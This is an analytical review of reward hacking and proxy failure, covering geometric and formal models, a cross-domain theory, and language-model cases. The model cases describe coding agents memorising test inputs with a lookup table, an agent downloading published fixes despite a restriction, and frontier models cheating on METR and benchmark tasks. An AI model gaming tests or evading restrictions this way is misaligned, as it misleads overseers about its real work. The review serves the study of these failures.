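Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, but that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition includes disagreements between proxy and target that an optimiser is unlikely to run into. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy might undervalue solving climate change, but the robot will not solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, we cannot infer from hackability whether the policy that training actually produces does well or badly. Hackability also cannot help explain why proxies fail in some domains and hold in others, because nearly every proxy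 in every domain is hackable.

### Following the path of optimisation

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) follow an optimiser step by step, which is closer to what happens in practice. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the target each have a direction in which their expected reward increases fastest.

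A two-dimensional example shows how a failure develops. Each policy is a point (x, y), with x between −3 and 3 and y between −1 and 1. The proxy is x + 2y and the target is 2y − x, so their directions are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), the optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary y = 1 at the point (0.5, 1). By then the proxy has risen from 0 to 2.5 and the target from 0 to 1.5. The optimiser then raises the proxy further by moving along the boundary towards larger x, until it reaches the corner at (3, 1). There the proxy is 5 and the target is −1, which is below its starting value of 0.

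The formulas for the proxy and the target did not change, but their relationship along the path reversed because the wall blocked the direction in which they agreed. The ten-unit budget is similar, except that the optimiser starts at the constraint and the reversal comes from the curved target. In Karwowski and colleagues' account, the first stretch from the interior always raises the target if the proxy and target directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Each later wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk that the target falls grows with optimisation pressure. A fall is not certain, because the optimiser may hit a wall along which both quantities rise.

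"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports how often the target falls in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each world, the researchers drew a target reward and a second random reward, then mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They raised the optimisation pressure and checked whether the target ended below its best earlier value. It did so in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. The paper's introduction describes the effect as occurring "with high probability", but the later phrase "common (albeit not universal)" fits the figure better. The figure also depends on how the proxies were generated. Developers do not build reward functions by mixing the right one with a random one, so the 19.3% is poor evidence about how often real proxies fail.

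The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the target is at most θ. According to Karwowski and colleagues, optimisation should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the rate at which the proxy rises when nothing blocks the path. (Their pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.) In the example ‖R‖ is √5, or 2.24, and the sine of the angle is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. Before the wall the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, and along the wall it gains only 1. The rule therefore stops the optimiser at the wall, where the target is at its peak.

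The rule guards against every target within the angle θ, so it can give up reward that further optimisation would have gained. Suppose the target had been 2.2x + 0.4y, which is also 53 degrees from the proxy but on the other side. Stopping at the wall would again have given 1.5, but continuing to the corner would have given 7. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer underestimates the angle.

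A small angle between the proxy and the target makes a fall in the target less likely, but the fall can still be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy attaches a little reward to an intermediate step towards the real goal, and shows that the best policy under this proxy can be to stay at that step for good. The same thing can happen in the two-dimensional picture if x runs from −100 to 100. With y + 0.05x as the proxy and y − 0.05x as the target, the directions are less than 6 degrees apart. Full optimisation still takes the target from 0 to −4, because x can increase so far, and increasing it raises the proxy while lowering the target.

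### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

This kind of geometric analysis assumes a world small enough to describe completely. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking in large models to three forces that act together.

The first force is compression. An evaluator reduces the many features people care about, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a score, so different behaviours can receive the same score. A checker that looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish a sound proof from an invented argument that reaches the same answer. The second force is amplification, as training moves the model towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. The third is co-adaptation. Developers repair the evaluator and the model adapts to the repair, but this cycle may leave both with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

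Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, find shortcuts that look like real reasoning, manipulate the judge, or tamper with its environment, for example by editing tests. They expect more capable models to move up these levels.

The hypothesis is useful for organising examples, but parts of it are not established. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimisation through such a bottleneck. Wahi objects that compression does not by itself force hacking, because a single score can preserve the whole ranking that a task requires. The two-room cleaning proxy is an example of harmless compression, as long as the robot does not act at random. The larger gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in weaker coding models are also evidence, though not conclusive, against the suggestion that hacking gets worse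 as models become more capable.

Co-adaptation is the most distinctive of the three forces, but many experiments cannot test it. A study that optimises against a fixed reward model has no repairs for the system to adapt to. If the target still falls, the result can support only the other two forces.

### One target, two proxies

Wahi's formal framework treats training, selection and prompt changes as ways of changing the probabilities of a system's outputs. An optimiser maximises a proxy, limited by a budget and by the output distributions it can reach. Wahi illustrates this with a system that has only five possible outputs, so the results can be calculated exactly.

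| Output | Starting probability | Target | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before optimisation, the average target value is 0.31. Under best-of-n selection with proxy A, it rises to 0.68 at eight candidates, because selection replaces the worthless output a with b and c. With more candidates, the overrated outputs d and e appear more often and outscore the others whenever they do. The average falls below its starting value at about 90 candidates and approaches 0.10, the value of e, as the number grows.

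Proxy B matches the target exactly on three outputs and nearly matches it on c. Its only large error is on a, the most common output. The target falls immediately, to 0.18 with two candidates and 0.05 with four.

Proxy A shows that a proxy can fail without compression. It gives all five outputs different scores, so it does not merge any behaviours that differ on the target, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Blind spots of the kind Wang and colleagues describe are therefore only one source of harmful errors.

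Someone who audited 100 ordinary outputs would see output a, which is worthless, about 50 times and discover at once that proxy B overrates it. They would see d and e only about four times in total, and could reasonably conclude that proxy A was accurate.

Wahi also compares best-of-n with two other methods. The first can shift probability freely among the outputs but is penalised for moving away from the starting distribution, as in much reinforcement learning. With proxy A, its average target value peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The second can move the distribution only a limited distance along a fixed line, a rough stand-in for prompt changes. This limit protects the target from proxy A's rare error, and the average ends at 0.60 because the method cannot concentrate entirely on e. It does not protect the target from proxy B's more common error, and the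 average ends at 0.04.

This makes distance from the starting system an unreliable guide to exploitability, as a second example from Wahi shows. Three outputs start out equally likely and all have a target value of zero, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One optimiser can either keep these probabilities or change them to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Another can keep them or change them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first can reach a KL divergence of 0.280 and the second only 0.013. But the first can only make the overrated output less likely, so its largest possible gap between proxy and target is the initial 0.33. The second can make that output more likely, which raises the gap to 0.40. Because the target value never changes, the example shows how far the proxy can overestimate the target but does not demonstrate a decline in the target. It also shows why equal KL divergence in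 two domains need not mean equal exposure to a proxy's errors.

Some errors in a proxy can even help improve the target. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement. In the simplest version of their model, the upward push on an output equals its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer scoring 0.6 half the time, an excellent answer scoring 1 one time in a hundred, and answers scoring 0 the rest of the time. The average is 0.31. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.145 and the push on the excellent one is 0.007, so training mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the proxy wrongly scores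 the mediocre answer at zero, only the excellent answer gets an upward push, and the target can improve faster than under a perfect reward.

By the same reasoning, errors on very improbable outputs do almost no harm over a limited period of this kind of training, because they change the model very little. They can still matter under best-of-n. In Wahi's example, output e has an initial probability of half a percent, but after about 140 draws it is more likely than not to have appeared, and proxy A then selects it. The same scoring error can therefore be serious under one optimiser and negligible under another. Shang and colleagues' proofs cover only a simplified model with a single input, but in their experiments with real language models, measures of reward model quality that allowed for these differences usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy did.

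### What would count against each account

Skalse and colleagues' theorem and the other proofs are mathematical, so experiments cannot refute them, but experiments can show that the assumptions do not describe a particular system or that something else caused a particular failure. The table lists observations that would show one or the other.

| Account | What it assumes | Observation that would count against it |
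|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Errors are unrelated to the target | Selection pushes the target below its starting level |
| Extremal | The proxy is accurate under ordinary conditions and wrong under extreme ones | The proxy is just as wrong about ordinary outputs |
| Causal | An intervention raises the score without whatever used to produce high scores | Outputs that scored highly before the intervention are just as bad |
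| Adversarial | Another party with different aims responds to the metric | The same failure appears when nothing in the system can respond to the metric |
| Shared budget | Measured and unmeasured qualities compete for limited resources | The target falls while the unmeasured qualities hold steady |
| Geometric | Rewards add up over a finite world, and the optimiser takes roughly the steepest path | The target falls before the optimiser meets any constraint, although the angle is below 90 degrees |
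| Proxy compression | The score loses information, and optimisation exploits the loss | Restoring the lost information leaves the exploit unchanged |

Most of these rows are compatible with a curve that rises and then falls, so the shape alone is weak evidence of the cause. To distinguish the accounts, we need measurements that a plot of proxy against target does not contain, such as the value of the unmeasured quality at each level of optimisation pressure, or the proxy's error on outputs from before optimisation began. The proxy compression row is the hardest to apply because almost any failure can be explained afterwards as lost information. A fair test has to specify in advance which information the score has lost and which exploit should follow.

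## What makes two failures the same kind of failure

Noise, unfamiliar conditions and shared budgets can each make a proxy diverge from its target, and a more general theory might explain all three. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose such a theory in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that a single phenomenon, which they call proxy failure, occurs in governments, companies, brains, animals and machine learning. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with twenty commentaries, several of which dispute how widely the theory applies.

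Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared the plague paid residents for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed. Some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their worthless stock and the rat population surged.

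### The argument for one phenomenon

John and colleagues describe every case using four roles. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents based on a proxy. None of the roles requires a mind, and an "agent" can be anything that has several ways of producing the proxy.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rats' tails |
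| Mate choice | Females | A fit mate | Males | Bright colouring |
| Addiction | The brain system that prioritises behaviour | Wellbeing | Competing neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals |
| Social media | The company | Entertainment | Videos and other content | Clicks and time on the platform |

The argument has five steps:

1. A regulator with a complex goal usually needs a proxy, for much the same reasons that AI developers do.
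2. The regulator's feedback depends on the proxy, so whatever raises the proxy becomes more common.
3. In a complex system there are many causal routes to the proxy, and some of them do little or nothing for the goal.
4. Feedback therefore creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart.
5. The proxy and the goal diverge unless something counteracts this pressure.

Steps 2 and 3 are the theory's two conditions for pressure. John and colleagues use a diagram with three groups of causes to explain how these conditions combine. Causes in c1 promote only the goal, those in c2 promote both the goal and the proxy, and those in c3 promote only the proxy. In Hanoi, keeping food waste away from rats would be c1, killing rats is c2 and farming them is c3. The officials paid for tails to encourage killing, but payment also encouraged farming. For a coding agent, writing correct code is c2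 and memorising the test inputs is c3. Clear documentation is c1 if no test checks it.

Some of the best evidence that this can happen without any intention comes from animals. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males, and biologists often regard carotenoids, a family of red to yellow pigments, as a reliable sign of fitness. Some male fish instead make a different pigment that may be easier to produce. Some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. Both are c3 causes, and natural selection can spread them.

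The two conditions do not quite establish step 4, because a route that raises only the proxy must also take less effort than the intended one for the same gain in the proxy. Suppose an hour of hunting rats yields four tails. If an hour of farming them yields ten, people will farm, but if it yields three they will keep hunting, even though both conditions hold. John and colleagues say that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort, and that complex systems are more likely to contain such actions, though they add that their hypothesis about complexity still needs rigorous testing. The argument is therefore about probabilities, which could differ a good deal between domains.

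The diagram also covers cases with different consequences. If gaming the proxy only diverts effort from useful work, the goal may stop improving. Rat farming did direct damage by adding rats. John and colleagues acknowledge that the Hanoi case needs an extra arrow to show that producing more of the proxy harms the goal.

### Pressure without failure

Pressure towards failure does not guarantee failure. John and colleagues describe several constraints:

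- Some signals have a direct causal link to the goal, so agents cannot fake them.
- Others become inflated but stay informative, because everyone's score rises and the ranking survives.
- A regulator may tolerate some noise.
- The regulator may itself face selection. A sales department that inflates its figures can bankrupt the company, so managers have a reason to stop it.

This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A proxy's failure can be attributed to the pressure and its success to some constraint that resisted the pressure, so either result fits the theory. For a fair test, researchers have to name the constraint beforehand and show that the proxy fails without it. The theory's most testable prediction is about selection on regulators. John and colleagues expect failures to be more persistent and far-reaching in institutions whose regulators face few constraints.

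### Objections from the commentaries

Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, argues that two of the ecological examples are not failures. In one, peahens prefer males with large, bright tails even though such tails make males less healthy. Evolution favours peahens with many grandchildren, and the tail is an accurate proxy for that goal because a healthy, drab son who attracts no mates produces none. The preference looks like a failure if the peahen's goal is instead taken to be healthy offspring.

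The other example concerns newborn marsupials, which must race to their mother's teats because there are sometimes too few for all of them. John and colleagues suggest that the mother uses speed as a proxy for quality, and that infants overinvest in strong forearms to win. Nonacs replies that winning a teat gives a newborn no evolutionary benefit if it dies before reproducing. Selection should therefore balance forearm strength against later survival, which also suits the mother.

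Tuomas Pernu similarly argues that in addiction, drug use may be a failure for the whole person even though the dopamine system is working as it should. Both objections are strong where nobody can say what the goal is, as in evolution. They are weaker in AI, where a developer can write down the target before the experiment, but researchers who wait until afterwards to write it down face the same problem.

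Nonacs also gives an example of an inaccurate proxy that survives. Many dangerous animals have bright warning colours, and harmless species mimic them. Suppose a predator gains 1 from a meal and loses 20 by attacking a dangerous animal. It is better off avoiding brightly coloured prey as long as more than one in 21 is dangerous, so the signal remains useful even if 95% of the animals that display it are mimics. Whether agents can exploit a proxy is therefore a separate question from whether the regulator should abandon it.

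The psychologist Bruce Burns shows that the four roles easily fit something that does not behave like proxy failure. People often judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In this case, the decision-making system is the regulator, memory is the agent, the true frequency is the goal and ease of recall is the proxy. This shortcut can mislead, for instance after heavy media coverage of a rare event, but it does not seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because memory has no goals that conflict with the decision-making system's. Conflicting goals cannot be necessary for every failure, though, because performance on the target can still fall in best-of-n selection, where the "agents" are candidate outputs, which have no goals.

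Feedback is also missing from some examples in a commentary by Jakob Kapeller and co-authors. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20% to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers without payment. Profit is therefore a poor measure of how well these companies perform, even if nothing is making the measure worse. By contrast, citation counts influence careers and visibility, which affect later citations. Only this second kind of case clearly meets John and colleagues' definition. The difference between the two kinds matches the distinction between a fixed gap and divergence.

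Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe failures in which nothing was hard to measure. For example, a parent tells a child to put a tablet down, and the child puts it on the table and keeps watching. The request was clear and the child understood it. Adding more rules would only create more loopholes, but appealing to shared understanding ("you know what I mean") might work. They point out that this appeal would have no effect on a machine that merely optimises a given formula. They argue that if two failures need different remedies, a theory that treats them alike leaves out something important.

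### A shared description and a shared mechanism

John and colleagues set out to find a "unifying mechanism", but they say that the physical mechanisms vary from case to case and that they do not know what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. They seem to see unity at the level of function, judging by their treatment of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. They class the regressional and extremal mechanisms as problems of inference, and the causal and adversarial ones as problems of control. They call the last two "functionally equivalent" because they differ only in the mechanism by which the proxy is optimised.

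A pendulum clock and a quartz watch are functionally equivalent too. Both count the cycles of something that oscillates, which explains why both drift when the oscillator's rate changes. But we need to know how each one works to predict when it will run slow. A pendulum clock can run slow in hot weather because its rod lengthens, and we can infer little from this about when the watch will run slow.

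The same limit applies to evidence about proxies. If failures in two domains share a mechanism, we can use an experiment in one to learn when to expect failure in the other and what might prevent it. When the failures only fit the same description, the experiment gives us an idea of what to look for in the second domain, but we still have to check whether it is there.

Deciding whether two mechanisms are the same is not straightforward either. Many philosophers hold that a natural kind, such as a species or a disease, is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. This suggests splitting a category if different mechanisms produce its members, and merging two categories if the same mechanism produces both. Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that this rule cannot settle disputes by itself, because whether two mechanisms are of the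 same type, and even where one ends and another begins, depends partly on convention.

One coding agent wrote a lookup table instead of a compiler. We could accurately describe this failure as storing the answers to known test inputs, exploiting an incomplete check, or raising a score without doing the work. Few other failures fit the first description, but the last is broad enough to include rat farming. The facts of the case therefore do not determine how many other failures are of the same kind.

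Some groupings are still better than others. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that the mechanism of a disease explains why its symptoms, biological signs, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together. Two patients may both have a fever, but if one has a bacterial infection and the other a viral one, an antibiotic can help only the first. A doctor who groups them by fever alone will predict the effect of treatment badly. Groupings of proxy failures can be judged the same way, by how well they support predictions about new cases.

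### Four tests of sameness

One test is whether the roles correspond one to one. This test is easy to apply but also easy to pass, as Burns's example shows. The same case can often fit in more than one way. When a developer trains a model against a reward, we might call the developer the regulator and the model the agent, but John and colleagues, in their AI examples, treat the system's architecture as the regulator and its possible strategies or outcomes as the agents. A mismatch can still be informative. If nothing selects or rewards on the basis of the proxy, as in Kapeller's publishing example before any feedback begins, then optimisation is not causing the problem.

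Another test is whether the target responds to pressure in the same way. The shape of a curve is weak evidence either way, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves and one mechanism can produce an early or a late peak. Changing something that should matter under the proposed mechanism is more informative. In Yano and colleagues' model, halving the difference in spread between the scores of right and wrong answers raises the turning point to its fourth power. A turning point that moved as predicted in two domains would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than two similar curves.

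A third test is whether the same remedy works on both failures. One remedy, discounting extreme scores, pulls each score towards the average, and pulls noisier scores harder. A second, limiting distance, keeps the system close to its starting behaviour. A third remedy, removing the shortcut, changes the evaluation so that a particular trick no longer raises the score.

| Source of error | Discount extreme scores | Limit distance | Remove the shortcut |
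|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional: random noise | Corrects the overestimate | Reduces the overestimate but gives up real quality | There is no shortcut to remove |
| Extremal: the proxy is wrong in unfamiliar conditions | Little help if the most extreme outputs still score highest | Helps if outputs stay where the proxy is accurate | May give up real gains, because the behaviour helps in moderation |
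| Causal: something raises the score without raising quality | Little help if the trick still scores highest | Little help if the trick is close to the starting behaviour | Helps until optimisation finds another trick |

The earlier examples show why the remedies differ. When quality and noise have the same normal distribution, halving every score gives the right estimate of quality but does not change which output wins, and the output with the highest score is still the best choice. Discounting changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one output scores 3 from a judge whose noise has three times the variance of quality, and another scores 2 from a judge whose noise has a third of the variance of quality. The best estimates of their quality are 0.75 and 1.5, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

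Limiting distance does harm in this setting, because choosing from fewer candidates reduces real quality by as much as it reduces the overestimate.

The reverse is true of the extremal error. In the example of answer length, where quality is x − x²/10 and the reward model predicts x, halving the scores still favours the longest answer, but limiting the length helps. A limit of 500 words (x = 5) gives a quality of 2.5, the best possible. A more cautious limit of 100 words, the range covered by the reward model's training data, gives only 0.9.

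Neither remedy fixes a causal mismatch when the starting model already uses the trick often. Suppose a judge gives extra credit for a stock phrase that adds nothing, and the starting model uses the phrase in half of its answers. Discounting all scores equally leaves the phrase with an advantage. Raising the phrase's share of answers to 99% takes only about as much KL divergence as choosing the best of four candidates, so a KL limit strict enough to prevent that increase would also rule out very mild selection. The developer has to change the judge so that it stops giving credit for the phrase.

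How long a remedy lasts is also informative when an adversary is involved, because an adversary, unlike random noise, can adapt to the correction. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents exploit a proxy, regulators respond, and agents exploit the revised version. For example, early primate embryos produce a hormone that imitates one of the mother's own, and mothers originally used the embryo's hormone as a sign that it was viable. Embryos now produce huge amounts of the hormone, and mothers require that much.

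The remedy test can mislead because some remedies work on almost any failure. Aspirin, for example, lowers a fever whatever the infection. John and colleagues report that economic models repeatedly recommend weaker incentives when workers can distort the measure of their performance. Stopping optimisation early is a similarly general precaution. If it helps in two domains, that shows too much optimisation was harmful in both, but not why. Only a remedy aimed at one cause can distinguish between mechanisms.

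The most demanding test is whether the same conditions also predict where failure does not occur. Keith Harris, a biologist who models animal signals, gives two reasons why a signal might stay reliable. Exaggerating it may do the animal more harm than good, or the animal may be physically unable to exaggerate it. The two kinds of signal look identical until exaggeration becomes less harmful, and then only the first kind stops being reliable. Harris suggests testing whether the limit on the signal is related to that harm at all.

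Software tests could remain reliable for similar reasons. There may be too many test cases for an agent to memorise easily, or the tests may use fresh inputs that the agent has never seen. Easier memorisation would make the large set of tests less reliable but would not affect the tests with fresh inputs. Two successful proxies can therefore differ in kind, just as two failures can. A theory that predicts both the failures and the exceptions in a new domain has passed a much harder test than one that only explains failures afterwards.

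The tests give mixed results for two AI cases, the compiler's lookup table and Wahi's rewritten prompt, which raised a judge's pass rate without improving the detection of defects. The roles correspond, and in both cases the score rose without the work that should have raised it. Neither case has a curve of target against pressure, so the second test cannot be applied. The remedies differ, because fresh inputs would expose the lookup table, but a judge that favours certain vocabulary would still favour it on fresh inputs. Together the cases support the broad claim that optimisation finds shortcuts to a high score, but a repair that worked for one would probably not work for the other.

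## Cases from language models

The compiler's lookup table and Wahi's rewritten prompt each show only one point in an optimisation process. To see a proxy diverge from its target, researchers have to measure both repeatedly as optimisation pressure grows. They have done this most thoroughly for learned reward models, and less completely for coding tests, tuned prompts and public leaderboards.

### Learned reward models

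In the classic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) asked how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. The smaller models were the proxies, and the gold model's score was the target measure.

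Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

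The constant α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

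Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. At 1,000 candidates, the gain is only 5% below its peak, and it would take about 24 million candidates to bring it to zero. A proxy can therefore show the typical rise and fall while a developer using best-of-n would barely notice it.

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas before choosing these, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data on up to 1,000 candidates, also predicted the results well for up to 60,000, as the KL divergence rose from about 6 to about 10. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support, and it cannot be right near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

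Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so optimisation against them did less damage. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Making the optimised model larger did not make the gold score peak earlier, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early, in that it limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

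They attribute most of the decline to extremal errors, which arise when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Normally distributed noise would not make the gold score fall, and independent errors with heavy tails could not push it below its starting level. The fitted formulas give scores that fall below that level without limit, but only when extrapolated far beyond most practical uses.

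The main weakness is that the gold model, rather than a person, judges the answers, and it shares an architecture with the proxies. If they also share errors, the gold model would overrate the same answers as the proxies, and real quality could peak earlier than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also point out that their set-up leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and the answers people want.

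Later work removed some of these restrictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The target measure was how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support any one formula.

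Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the optimised model stays within a KL divergence of K, and M comparisons are available, the average gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

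where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The first limit applies because a model that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate much on good answers. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the rest. Choosing the best of the relevant answers among them is much like best-of-n, where the gain also grows with the square root of a logarithm.

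Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from a different model family, which makes shared errors less likely than in the original experiment. They used up to 300,000 comparisons, and a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter, and each tenfold increase in data makes about 2.3 more units of KL divergence worthwhile. The point at which optimisation stops helping therefore depends on the amount of comparison data used to train the proxy as well as on the proxy's design. The law gives an upper limit on the benefit but does not predict how far quality falls if a developer optimises too far.

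A hand-written proxy can fail in a similar way. In *Better Call Reward*, a formula rewarded a model for citing cases, using legal terms and writing at length. During training, the reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. The answer had to come last, and the responses had grown to fill a limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). A higher limit might have preserved many of the answers.

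In this case, the choice of target measure also determines whether the result looks like a collapse or hardly any change. In the training logs, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. On the 320 questions, that measure falls only from 0.10 to about 0.04, because the model was near chance to begin with and the right and wrong answers it lost had almost cancelled out.

### Tests for coding agents

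Benchmarks for coding agents often use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution to each task is public. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to repair software. The team had removed each project's later history from the agent's working copy, but late in training the agent learned to download the published fix over the network. The team could not simply disconnect the agent, which also needed the network to install software and read documentation.

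Instead, the team added a rule that blocks requests likely to retrieve the project's own history and tells the agent that such requests are prohibited. Team members read through the agent's work and found that the rule had effectively eliminated the shortcuts. In training with the rule, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130, which suggests that the agent was doing more of the work itself.

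The team plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such repairs, against training steps with and without the blocker. This design is good because it changes the available shortcut without changing the task. It also shows that the exploit emerged during training. But the score without the blocker mixes genuine repairs with retrieved ones, so the curves do not show whether the agent's real ability was falling, flat or rising more slowly.

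*hacktrace* (2026) reports ten training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions and had no penalty for hacking. Seven produced a model that passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on only 1.7%, or one problem in 60. Two runs collapsed and produced nothing that passed. The model in the remaining run did not hack the tests, but it passed the visible ones on only 8% of problems. The same proxy under the same pressure can therefore give different results, and a study with a single run could have reported any of them.

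A penalty helped, but not reliably. One run with the penalty passed all the tests on 38% of problems, while another still passed the visible tests on 92% and all the tests on 7%.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares training without any intervention to training with two versions of a method that discourages hacking. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of hacked solutions fell from 75% to 44% with the weaker version and 16% with the stronger one. Scores on LeetCode programming problems rose from 14.0 to 16.2 and 24.5, respectively. Scores also improved on two other programming benchmarks, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed the same ordering. Programming improved as hacking fell, but the experiment varied the remedy, not the optimisation pressure. All the models in these two experiments, like the Qwen Team's own, come from the Qwen family, so the results are not fully independent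 evidence.

SpecBench covers more developers' models and much larger programs. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widens by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. No program under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while some programs over 25,000 lines had gaps of 100 points. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and longer programs are also harder to write, so the trend does not directly measure the effect of optimisation.

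Their results by search step come closer. The gap between visible and hidden scores did not close as the agents revised their programs. For two of the three agents, it started small and grew. The largest gaps persisted and often widened. But a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse program. If revision raises the visible score from 50% to 90% and the hidden score from 40% to 60%, the gap triples even though the program improves.

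In at least one case, the program did get worse. Before the search for a C compiler produced the lookup table, it had found a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The proxy caused this loss directly, because the search procedure chose by visible score and therefore discarded the working compiler.

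Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share the information needed for combined queries. Better tests can give agents guidance they lack, but not skill. Adding combined queries to the visible tests cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but similar additions widened the gap for the compiler by 25 points.

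METR had a different problem when it tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test. The lower figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly.

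METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. That figure counts tries at hacking whether or not they succeeded, and the early version may have been unusually easy to exploit.

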